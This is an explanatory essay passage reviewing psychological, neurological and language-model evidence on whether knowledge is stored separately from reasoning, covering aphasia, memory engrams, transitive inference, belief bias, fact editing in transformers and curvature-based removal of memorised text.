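A semantic network of labelled nodes doesn't naturally predict this. In the usual version, "tiger" connects to a more general node, which connects to "animal", so a person can reach the general nodes only through the specific ones. Destroying the "tiger" node, or the link above it, should leave the person unable to say that a tiger is an animal. Defenders of the model could add a direct link from each specific thing to each general category, but they would then need to explain why the disease spares those links.

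Rumelhart's network does better. After 200 passes through its training statements, it could tell plants from animals but still grouped pines with daisies. It separated trees from flowers and birds from fish only later. The network learns what animals have in common from all the animals, so its patterns for animals and plants come to differ a lot, while its patterns for two similar animals differ only a little. Damage that blurred all the patterns would wipe out the small differences before the large ones. This is probably the best evidence from brain damage that general knowledge is distributed, though a representationalist can point out that people must have stored "it's an animal" about a great many things, and that well-used items may be harder to destroy.

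Semantic dementia doesn't erase one fact and leave related facts intact, as Henry's nap did. That isn't strong evidence against separability, because brain damage could destroy many separately stored facts at once, just as a flood could ruin a whole drawer of separate files. It also isn't always clear that the knowledge has gone. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* distinguishes losing stored information from losing access to it, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do for healthy people. Patients who get the same item wrong in both words and pictures have probably lost the information, whereas those who fail only with the word still have it.

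Semantic dementia comes closer to separating knowledge from reasoning. *Semantic word category processing in semantic dementia and posterior cortical atrophy* reports that, until late in the disease, patients can do simple calculations, solve problems that don't involve words, and remember events relatively well. Unlike H.M., who could reason but not learn new facts, these patients lose facts they have long known while still being able to reason. However, the problems they can still solve supply all the information needed. Someone who no longer knows what a tiger is can't draw conclusions about tigers, and the tests don't show whether that person has lost facts to reason from or part of the mechanism for reasoning about animals.

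### Reasoning without language

If people stored their beliefs as sentences of English or another spoken language, a person who lost language should lose the use of those beliefs. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, tested two men with global aphasia, a severe loss of language, after massive damage to the left side of the brain. The men looked at line drawings and judged whether the events in them were plausible. For example, some drawings showed a police officer arresting a criminal, and others showed the criminal arresting the officer. Both versions contained the same characters, so the men had to work out who was doing what to whom.

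The men were very bad at matching sentences to these pictures, but they judged the plausibility of the pictures almost as well as healthy people their age. So they still knew what police officers and criminals typically do, and could use that knowledge. When healthy people judged the same pictures in a scanner, their language areas became active, though less than for sentences. The language areas seem to be involved in these judgments but not necessary for them.

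Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended this to logic. People with severe aphasia did well on the logical problems they were given. In healthy people, brain scans showed that working out rules engaged a network involved in many kinds of demanding task, while judging whether conclusions followed from premises engaged areas outside both that network and the language areas.

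*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, by contrast, reports that people did badly at reasoning when their aphasia was so severe that they often couldn't match a single word to a picture. It suggests that the patients who reasoned well in earlier studies had mainly lost grammar, and may have kept enough inner speech to reason with. However, large injuries can damage more than language, so a person who reasons well without language is stronger evidence about whether reasoning needs language than a group who have lost both. It is harder to establish whether anyone tested so far has lost *all* inner speech.

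These findings count against the view that beliefs are stored in English, but Fodor never proposed that. He thought people have a language of thought before they learn to speak. His view fits the men with aphasia well, since they could still tell who was arresting whom. But their ability also fits the view that they were using maps, or a network whose patterns differ when the roles are reversed.

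### Cells that hold a memory

Since 2012, neuroscientists have been able to find some of the cells that hold a memory in a mouse and switch them on. They alter the mouse's genes so that any neuron that is very active during a chosen period makes a light-sensitive protein. They set this period by changing the mouse's diet, and later shine light into its brain through a thin fibre to make those neurons fire.

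Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues, in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT, used this method to label hippocampal cells while mice received electric shocks in a box. They then put the mice in a different box, where nothing bad had happened. When the light came on, the mice froze, as frightened mice do. The light did not have this effect on mice whose cells had been labelled in a box without shocks.

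A year later the same laboratory created a false memory. The experimenters labelled the cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. The next day they reactivated those cells while shocking the mouse in a second box. Afterwards the mouse froze in the harmless box, where it had never been shocked, but not in an unfamiliar third one. In 2015 the laboratory trained mice to fear a box and soon afterwards gave them a drug that stops the brain from making new proteins. The next day the mice seemed to have forgotten, yet shining light on the cells labelled during training still made them freeze. This is the best physical evidence that a memory can survive when an animal can no longer retrieve it by normal means.

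The false memory experiment closely resembles Dennett's story of a scientist who tries to wire a single belief into Tom's brain. But no experiment of this kind has isolated a propositional belief. A mouse that freezes in a box may believe that the box is dangerous, or the box may simply make it afraid, and it would freeze in either case. It would be better evidence of a belief if the mouse used what it had acquired in several different inferences, or if its brain distinguished "this box is dangerous" from "this box is not dangerous" by something like a "not". The experimenters also knew what the cells were for because they had labelled them while the mouse was learning, not because they could read the memory.

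Experiments on people come closer to showing how facts are stored, but they have the same difficulty. In 2015 Matias Ison, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They showed the patients pictures of a familiar person in front of a landmark. Some neurons that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark as well, in some cases after a single pairing. This shows that the neurons had come to link the two, but they would respond the same way whether the patient believed that the person had visited the landmark or that the picture was fake and the person had never been there.

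### Memories that move

The cells that represent a stored item can change over time, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*. In a 2013 study, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed hippocampal neurons in mice for 45 days. The sets of cells active in a familiar place on any two days overlapped by only about 15 to 25%, although the cells that reappeared usually signalled the same location. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded cells in another part of the brain in mice running a maze they already knew well. Over a few weeks, many of the cells changed which part of the task they responded to, but the mice performed as well as before.

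In 2021 Carl Schoonover and colleagues trained a program to identify smells from the activity of a mouse's smell cortex. After about a month, the same program did little better than guessing. Any part of the brain that reads this activity must either keep adjusting or rely on some feature of it that the program missed. This drift counts against the idea that a belief stays in one fixed place in the brain. It doesn't refute representationalism, because a computer can move a file around its disk without changing the file's contents. But the computer keeps a record of where it moved the file, and it isn't clear what would do that in a brain.

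Connectionists can explain drift more easily, since many different sets of weights give the same answers and learning something new shifts the weights anyway. Drift suits dispositionalists best, because the mouse's ability to run the maze outlasts any particular arrangement of the cells involved. But the recordings show which cells are active, not how strongly they are connected, so a stable pattern of connections could underlie some of the drift. They also come from mice running mazes and smelling odours, and nobody has yet tracked a fact like the capital of New Jersey in a human brain for a month.

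## Evidence from how people reason with what they know

Nobody can yet read a belief directly from a person's brain, but people's response times and mistakes give some idea of how they use what they know. If people reason by fetching stored statements and combining them, as a theorem prover does with a database, a conclusion that depends on more statements should be harder to reach. Someone who has forgotten the statements shouldn't be able to reach it at all. Experiments have contradicted both predictions, though not in every kind of task.

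### The distance effect

Someone who learns that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol can work out that Alice is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this a *transitive inference*. As Zentall (2023) explains in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, Jean Piaget thought that children couldn't do this until they were about seven, but Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso suspected that younger children were just forgetting the premises. They trained children thoroughly on each neighbouring pair of five rods, A to E. Then they asked which of B and D was longer, a pair the children had never compared. A child could get A right by remembering that A is always the longer rod, but B and D had each been longer in one pair and shorter in another. Children as young as four chose correctly.

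Animals can do something similar. Experimenters reward an animal for choosing A over B, B over C, and so on, and then offer it B and D. Monkeys, rats, pigeons, crows and even fish tend to choose B.

Suppose the list has seven items, A to G, and the learner has practised the six neighbouring pairs. These pairs are usually the hardest to judge, and accuracy rises as the items get further apart. This is the *symbolic distance effect*. If the learner stored the pairs as six separate facts, neighbours should be the easiest, because deciding between B and C would take one fact, while deciding between B and F would take four (B to C, C to D, D to E and E to F).

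The effect is very robust in animals. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* (Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera, 2019) describes animals that saw the same few neighbouring pairs tens of thousands of times and still made the most errors on them. Some animals barely beat chance throughout training, then did much better as soon as testing began on more distant pairs they had never seen.

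The usual explanation is that the learner arranges all the items in a single order and compares their positions. If the items are one unit apart on a line, and each reading of a position has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit, the learner gets a pair *d* steps apart right with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*. This probability rises with *d*. A learner who instead chains premises, recalls each one with probability 0.9, and guesses if any is missing is right with probability 0.9ᵈ + (1 − 0.9ᵈ)/2, which falls as *d* grows.

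| Steps apart | Chaining premises | Comparing positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 76% |
| 2 | 91% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 98% |
| 4 | 83% | over 99% |

I chose these error rates for illustration only, but other rates would give the same two trends.

Some psychologists think that animals prefer B to D because they have learned how rewarding each item is, which doesn't require them to know the order or make an inference. In one version of this account, A always brings a reward and some of its value transfers to B, making B more attractive than D. Zentall thinks that the evidence mostly favours such simple accounts. He cites an experiment in which people learned the pairs by trial and error and then reliably preferred B to D, whether or not they had noticed that the items formed an order.

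Jensen, Alkan and colleagues tested the reward account with three macaques and 33 students in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (2017). They began each seven-item list with a block of trials on the last pair only, in which F was always right and G always wrong. If reward alone mattered, the learners should have preferred F to items they had never seen. The students did so at first, but quickly corrected themselves. The macaques, which had learned many such lists before, tended to avoid F from the first trial. They seem to have learned something about how these lists work. By the end, the macaques showed a clear distance effect in their accuracy, while the students showed it mainly in their response speed.

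The distance effect is good evidence against the view that people store only the premises they learned and chain them when asked a question. It is much weaker evidence about the format of what they store. Someone could store the sentences "B is second" and "F is sixth" and compare them as easily as two points on a line. Blurred positions don't require a format more like a line than a sentence, because the blur could arise when people compare items rather than in what they have stored. People also take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close, though they surely know exactly which digits they have seen. This digit effect also complicates the proposal to time people's answers about the eight planets, since 8 and 127 are much easier to compare than 8 and 9.

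Computer models don't settle the matter either. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera simulated three models that learned only from rewards and three that gave each item a position. The models with positions did better in more situations, but none of the six reproduced everything that people and animals do.

### Remembering the meaning

People often can't say which sentences they learned something from. In 1971 the psychologists John Bransford and Jeffery Franks read people sentences that each gave part of a scene, such as ants in a kitchen eating sweet jelly that was on a table. The full scene combined four simple ideas, and each sentence contained one, two or three of them. Afterwards people were most confident of having heard the sentence with all four ideas, although they had never heard it, and less confident of sentences with fewer ideas.

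The experiment suggests that listeners merged the ideas into one representation of the scene and kept little record of the sentences themselves. However, the longest sentence also contained the most familiar phrases, so listeners who merely added up how familiar the parts felt would also have been most confident of it. Even if people did merge the ideas, they could have stored them as one long sentence in the language of thought, a mental picture, or a pattern across a network. The experiment is mainly evidence against the idea that each sentence a person hears is stored as a separate item in memory.

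The words that logic depends on are often the first that people forget. Patson and Husband (2026), in *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension*, note that people remember words such as "some" and "all" less accurately than words such as "awards". Their participants read short stories in which, for example, someone won some of the awards at a science fair, which readers normally take to mean that he didn't win them all. Participants' answers showed traces of the unmentioned word "all" when they were tested in the same session, but not when they were tested 24 hours later. After a day, they seem to have remembered something closer to a general meaning than to the sentence and the other sentences it called to mind.

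Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, holds that people store two kinds of memory side by side. A verbatim trace keeps the exact details, and a gist trace keeps the general meaning. According to the theory, people often reason from the gist, so their reasoning can be accurate whether or not they remember the premises.

Brainerd and Johannes Kingma tested this in the 1980s by asking children to make transitive inferences and to recall the premises. Children who remembered the premises were no more likely to answer correctly than children who had forgotten them. This is hard to explain if people reason by retrieving the premises, since children who had forgotten them should have had to guess. Brainerd and Kingma proposed that the children had instead used a pattern they had noticed, such as that the sticks got longer towards one side.

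Michael Chapman and Ulman Lindenberger replied in 1992 that the usual test for independence could miss a real dependence between memory and reasoning. For example, a child might combine the premises while they are fresh and forget them before the memory question. Tasks also differ in how far a child can rely on gist. If the sticks are in order of length, a child can answer without relying on the premises, but this doesn't work when the premises arrive in a scrambled order and have nothing to do with position. So the result probably shows that people can reason without relying on the premises in some tasks, not that they generally do.

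Gist can also lead people to accept things that can't all be true. In *Deep distortions in faces and places*, Bialer and Brainerd (2025) imagine a witness to a robbery at a petrol station on a street with three of them. Asked whether it was the BP station, the witness says yes, but might have said yes to either of the others, because all three fit the gist. They then showed 118 students pictures of well-known faces, each with one statement, such as that it showed Alexander Hamilton, that it showed James Madison, or that it showed one or the other. Since each face belongs to one person, the more students accept one name, the fewer should accept another. That didn't happen, and the shares who accepted the single names added up to more than logic allows.

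No student accepted two names for the same face, because each student saw only one statement about it. The result compares different students' answers to different questions, but it still suggests that many of them weren't checking the name against a stored statement of who was in the picture. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street contradicted one another because they were divided into fragments, but a single vague memory could produce the contradictions among the students' answers.

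### Statements that people know to be false

A person who reasons from stored statements needs some way to keep the false ones out. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compared the mind to a library that must separate fiction from nonfiction. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, or tag only the novels. Tagging only the novels is less work, but a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone tags it. Gilbert and his colleagues attributed the first system to Descartes, who thought people understand an idea before accepting or rejecting it, and the second to Spinoza, who thought people accept an idea in understanding it and need a further step to reject it.

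If Spinoza was right, interrupting people just after they learn that a statement is false should leave them believing it. Gilbert and colleagues gave 35 students 28 statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor". After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button immediately. At the end, the students said which statements had been true.

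Interruption by a tone hardly affected memory for true statements, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false statements, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. Students mistook false statements for true ones 21% of the time without interruption and 33% with it. Spinoza's account predicts this increase, but it fell just short of statistical significance and explains only 12 of the 20 points lost. The other 8 points came from students saying they had received no verdict or had never seen the statement. Each student's score for interrupted false statements was based on only two statements.

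Later experiments have made the result look narrower. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out that people learn almost nothing from being told that a twyrin is not a doctor, but can infer from someone's not owning a television that he is unusual and perhaps bookish. They ran a similar experiment on 20 students and found Gilbert's effect only for statements that were uninformative when false. For the other statements, students may have stored what the falsehood implied, in which case there was no false statement in memory that needed a tag.

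In a second experiment, 16 students read statements about people and then had to recognise a related word quickly. They recognised the word faster after a statement marked true than after one marked false or one whose truth they didn't yet know. If they automatically accepted whatever they understood, the unverified statements should have sped up recognition as much as the true ones.

Another problem is that the score mixes memory with guesswork, because a student who can't remember the verdict still has to answer. Gilbert and colleagues had noticed this, and found that when students misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. But Nadarevic and Bell (2024) report in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* that studies using statistical models to separate memory from guessing mostly found that people remember truth and falsity equally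 well.

They also ran a larger test of their own and published their analysis plan in advance. They showed 208 people advertising claims for invented brands, some marked true with a green badge, some marked false with a red badge and some unchecked. Among people who saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the verdict was 62% for true claims and 66% for false ones. Among people who saw mostly false claims, it was 61% for true claims and 57% for false ones. Neither difference was significant. If people tagged only false claims, they shouldn't have been able to tell a confirmed claim from an unchecked one. The experiment is strong evidence against Spinoza's tagging system as a theory of what people store, but nobody interrupted the participants, so it doesn't test what happens when people are distracted.

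Some findings still favour Gilbert. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), he and two other psychologists gave people false details about a crime and asked them to recommend a sentence. Distracted readers recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime look worse and shorter ones when they made it look less serious, so they were apparently reasoning from details they had been told were false. *Illusory implications* reports that mere exposure to a premise can shift belief in what follows from it. People who had come across the claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since it began in 1903 changed their ratings of whether it was held during the world wars. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because ratings went up or down depending on what the premise implied.

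People also go on using information after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They read in one message that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and in a later one that the closet had been empty. Many people who remembered the correction still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the smoke and the explosions. They mentioned them much less when the messages included another cause, such as arson.

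This would be strange if correcting a belief simply removed it, like a card from a cabinet. But a database that stores its conclusions can behave in the same way, because deleting the statement about the closet leaves "the gas caused the explosions" in place. Removing one fact cleanly from a network with shared weights would also be hard. People keep the gas in the story until they have another cause to replace it, which fits Dennett's view that beliefs need others to fit around them.

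Corrections don't always leave such traces. In an experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who read only a correction of a claim that was new to them later reasoned less in line with the claim than people who had never seen it. When readers were distracted, the correction made their reasoning neither more nor less in line with the claim. If people accepted every claim they understood until they made the effort to reject it, the distracted readers should have believed the claim more.

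### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Theorem provers check an argument's form, regardless of whether its conclusion is true. People find this difficult. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) gave people *syllogisms*, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In one, the premises were that no nutritious things are cheap and some vitamin tablets are cheap, and the conclusion was that some vitamin tablets are not nutritious. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. In another, the premises were that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be a cigarette.

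The table gives the percentage of people who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, whether or not the conclusions followed, which is called *belief bias*. They still paid attention to logic and accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones. But the difference was 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable and only 18 points when it was believable. Perhaps people look hard for a flaw only when they dislike the conclusion.

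Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that a time limit makes belief bias worse, which suggests that the believable answer comes first and reasoning can override it. They also note that the bias persists when people take their time and reason aloud, so haste can't be the only cause.

Belief bias could arise even if people keep beliefs apart from reasoning, though it is sometimes taken to show that they don't. Someone who already has "some addictive things are not cigarettes" in memory might accept an argument for that conclusion without examining it. But if the bias also affects careful reasoning, the process that checks arguments responds to more than their form, unlike the rule for "P and Q" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine.

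### People and networks on the same problems

Transitive inference is one of the few tasks on which researchers have compared people and neural networks closely. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* models an experiment in which people had to merge two orders into one. Thirty-four volunteers learned which of two strange objects was more "brispy", an invented quality. The twelve objects formed two sets of six, and the volunteers trained only on pairs that were neighbours in the order of one set. Then, in a brain scanner, they got 86% of the neighbouring pairs right and 97% of the more distant pairs from the same set, which they had never practised.

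The experimenters then taught the volunteers that the least brispy object in the first set was more brispy than the most brispy object in the second. This took 20 trials, or about two minutes. That one fact settles the order of all 36 pairs with one object from each set, and many volunteers worked out the 35 they had not practised. Before they learned it, patterns of activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes represented the two sets along overlapping lines. Afterwards, the patterns represented all twelve objects along one longer line, and the more a volunteer's patterns had changed in this way, the more closely their answers fitted a single order.

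A theorem prover with a database would also get all 36 pairs from the one added fact, but it would do worse on distant pairs, whereas the volunteers did better on them. It also wouldn't behave like the less successful volunteers, who learned the linking fact but treated it as an exception and kept the two sets separate. An ordinary small network had matched people's choices almost exactly until then, but it too learned the fact as an exception, even after much more training on it. The experimenters then changed the training so that the network tracked how certain each relation was. When the linking fact moved one object, the objects firmly related to it moved too. Depending on how quickly the network became certain, it behaved like the successful or the unsuccessful volunteers.

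Other networks can merge orders without this change. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes trained networks that linked two four-item lists after only four trials with the linking pair, although they did poorly on pairs next to the link. So the ordinary network seems to have failed because of how it learned, rather than because it stored facts in shared weights.

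Russin and colleagues asked whether people can also reason as the chaining account describes. They distinguish a *geometric* strategy, which compares positions in an order learned earlier, from an *algebraic* one, which works through the premises step by step. Most people know that windmills are larger than toasters without ever having thought about it. But someone who hears that Max is taller than Owen, that Leo is taller than Max and that Owen is taller than Zoe may have to work out whether Leo or Zoe is taller.

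In their first experiment, 40 people learned the order of seven pictures over 100 trials with feedback. They compared these pictures from memory on one test, and on another they compared new pictures shown with clues that gave the full order. With the familiar pictures, accuracy rose with distance, as usual. With the new ones, accuracy fell with distance and people took much longer over distant pairs, as expected if they were chaining premises. Russin and colleagues know of no other animal that has shown this second pattern.

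People can therefore combine statements one by one. But the statements were on the screen, so people did not have to recall them. The experiment supports the idea that people work through explicit premises, and is much weaker evidence that they store such premises in memory. When people relied on memory, they showed the pattern that a single order predicts.

A second experiment combined this with belief bias. Each question gave eight statements about the weights of nine animals, and people had to answer according to the statements. For 49 people, the statements matched the animals' real weights. These people did better on distant pairs, so they were probably relying on what they already knew. For another 50 people, the statements put the animals in a shuffled order. This second group made more errors, especially where the statements contradicted the real order, and did worse on distant pairs.

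Russin and colleagues found the same patterns in artificial networks. They trained small *transformers*, the kind of network that language models use, and also tested existing language models on real facts such as the populations of countries. Of 18 language models, 15 did better on distant pairs when they relied on knowledge stored in their weights during training, and worse when they had to use new statements in their context. The models also had something like belief bias. In 81 of 110 combinations of a model and a kind of fact, a model that answered at once was more accurate when the statements in its context agreed with the real order than when they reversed it. Letting the models write out their reasoning improved their answers about reversed orders in 98 of the 110 combinations.

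The researchers could also interfere with a network's two strategies separately, which would be very hard to do in a person. When they erased the direction in a network's activations that encoded an item's place in the familiar order, the network lost much of its ability to answer from its weights but could still work out answers from the context. When they disabled a few of the components that read the context, the reverse happened. Disabling 32 of 4,096 such components was enough in one large language model, and the small transformers showed the same split.

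Brain research offers rough parallels. Damage to the hippocampus impairs rats' inferences about relations they have learned, and people with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not put names in order when the premises were given in scrambled order. In another experiment, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory made people better at judging new pairs after training, perhaps because they relied less on working things out as they learned. That study had only 11 people on each drug, and none of these studies shows that the two strategies use the same mechanisms in people as in networks.

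The strategy a network learned depended on its training. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 different orders of the same items. When a few orders came up most of the time, the networks learned those orders and were poor at using a new order given in the context. When all the orders came up equally often, the networks were good at using new orders and poor at remembering the old ones. Between these extremes, a single network could do both well.

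## Whether neural networks keep facts apart from reasoning

Russin and colleagues damaged a network's ability to answer from its weights but left it able to work out answers from its context. This is evidence against the common claim that a language model's knowledge and reasoning are the same thing.

The blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023) is by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, and Edward Hu, who was his doctoral student. They divide reasoning into a *world model*, which is knowledge of how things are, and an *inference machine*, which finds answers that fit that knowledge. They wrote that in language models "the world model and the inference machine are one and the same", and they thought this was why the models reasoned unreliably.

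### A small world model and a large inference machine

Bengio and Hu argue for a small world model and a large inference machine. The rules of Go fit on a page, but there are far too many possible games to search, so a network has to be very large to learn the shortcuts it needs to play like a champion. The extra size doesn't improve its knowledge of the rules. With limited data, a large network can fit every game it has seen in some needlessly complicated way and then go wrong on a new one. Bengio and Hu therefore think a single network trained to be both world model and inference machine will tend to have an overcomplicated picture of the world.

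One proposal is to keep facts in a world model and have a separate network, the inference machine, do the reasoning. The inference machine would practise on made-up questions, and the trainer would check its answers against the world model. Only computing power would limit the number of questions, so even a huge network wouldn't run out of examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go in roughly this way. Its programmers wrote the rules in ordinary code, and a large network learned to choose moves by playing against itself under those rules. Few subjects have rules as short and certain as Go's, though.

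Bengio and Hu allowed that the world model could be a neural network that scores how well an answer fits a question. They didn't say that people store their beliefs as sentences. They also described the brain as full of dense neural networks, and suggested that deliberate thinking may keep these consistent with "an implicitly represented but compact and modular world model". They think people, unlike language models, have compact knowledge made of reusable pieces. For example, a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road can change one rule and keep the rest. Much of the evidence they cite is about working memory, which holds only a few items at a time. This limit may push people towards compact knowledge, but it doesn't show how the brain stores that knowledge.

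*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) continues this work with a plan called Scientist AI, which now aims to separate understanding of the world from goals. Bengio says people can't do this. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it has learned.) The system would be a network trained to estimate P(*Y* | *X*, *D*), the probability that a statement *Y* is true given a context *X* and all the training data *D*. It would be an inference machine in the 2023 sense, because it would learn to quickly give the answers that ideal probabilistic reasoning would reach slowly.

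In Bengio's proposal, the training data would use one wording for statements known to be true, such as proven theorems, and another for things somebody merely wrote, such as tweets. These wordings resemble the tags in Gilbert's library, but they would mark the training text instead of items in memory. Bengio argues that a user could then ask whether something is true and get the system's own estimate, whereas today's models may just imitate what a person would say. The estimates would come from the weights, so the system could answer in sentences without storing any sentences. His guarantees of honesty hold only as data and computing power grow without limit.

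Bengio and Hu's claim about existing language models is easier to test. In one sense it is true by design, since ordinary language models have no separate part for facts and all their weights are trained together. But training might still lead some weights to mostly hold facts and others to mostly do the reasoning.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Researchers first tried to find and change single facts. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a block of hidden units, or neurons, which processes each word separately. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues searched these layers for facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They scrambled a model's representation of the words "Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored its original activations one place at a time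 to see which brought the answer back. The activations that did were mostly in the neurons of the middle layers, at the last word of the name.

They could then make the model put a landmark in a different city by changing the weights of one layer. They added the same kind of term that stored each fact in the two-weight network, a cue multiplied by an answer, and adjusted it to disturb other cues as little as possible. But the next year Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues found that where this search located a fact hardly predicted which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact used to be in the edited layer, because the new weights may override what the other layers still supply.

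Changing one fact in a model without side effects is still hard. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, describe the facts in a model's weights as entangled with its handling of language. Removing a fact usually takes further training, which often makes the model worse at other things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much as a person can lose access to a memory that is still stored.

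### Neurons with one main job

Facts might be hard to remove because each neuron does many unrelated things. A neuron in one image-recognition network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread such cases, and blames old network designs and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early image network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a network with an improved design and the same size and training data.

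The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, is best known for its claim that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave this technical support in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each word fragment, they kept only the most active neurons in the parts of a model they tested, 320 out of 4,096, and switched off the rest. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that single neurons describe how a model works about as compactly as the specially trained dictionaries of features that researchers had been using instead.

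The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that the 2.9% figure came from one model, and reported a similar test on 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word fragment, but more neurons in total. In one family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model used about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if most neurons have one job each, a large model may combine thousands of them to produce a single word.

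A neuron with a single function can also support unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that pushes the output towards "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact.

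This weakens one argument from the 1990s, since Ramsey and colleagues limited their case against beliefs to networks whose hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols. If most neurons in a language model do have one, the argument as stated doesn't apply to language models. The "John" neuron is a little like a word, since it recurs in different facts as a word recurs in different sentences. But these studies don't show that the neurons combine according to a grammar, and the "John" neuron alone doesn't represent who wrote the Gospel.

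### Removing the weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested more directly whether facts and reasoning depend on different weights. Their method uses the curvature of the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are. Slightly changing a trained network's weights in some fixed combination, called a direction, usually raises the loss. If a change of size ε raises it by about ½*c*ε², then *c* is the *curvature* in that direction. A small change in a direction with high curvature makes the network perform worse, while the same change in a direction with curvature near zero makes little difference.

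When a network has memorised a passage word for word, some directions have high curvature for that passage, because a small change along them can spoil the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction matters to only one passage in a thousand and has a curvature of 100 for that passage, while another matters to every passage and has a curvature of 2. Averaged over the thousand passages, the curvature is 0.1 in the first direction and 2 in the second. So in a large sample of text, the directions with low average curvature are the ones that few inputs use.

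Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, from about 20 million word fragments. They then removed the low-curvature components from the neurons' weights in three of the model's 32 layers and compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
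| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The original model could continue nearly all of the memorised passages exactly. After the edit, it could continue only 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of the famous quotations. A rival method, trained on examples of what to forget, did about as well on the training passages, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues gave their method no such examples, though they used some memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. Recitation therefore seems to depend on narrowly used weights, whatever the text.

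The edit harmed the model's ability to answer factual questions less than its ability to recite, and it did more harm when the model had to answer from its weights than when the answer was in its context. On one set of trivia questions, the model's score fell from 78% to 65% when it answered from its weights, but only from 76% to 72% when it had the relevant Wikipedia page in its context.

This is the best evidence that language models don't use all their weights equally for facts and for reasoning, but it doesn't show that they store facts separately. The edited model kept about three-quarters or more of its recall and lost a larger share of its arithmetic, which is a skill. In one word problem, it followed the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. If the removed weights had held the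 facts and the others had done the reasoning, the edit should have destroyed recall and left everything else alone.

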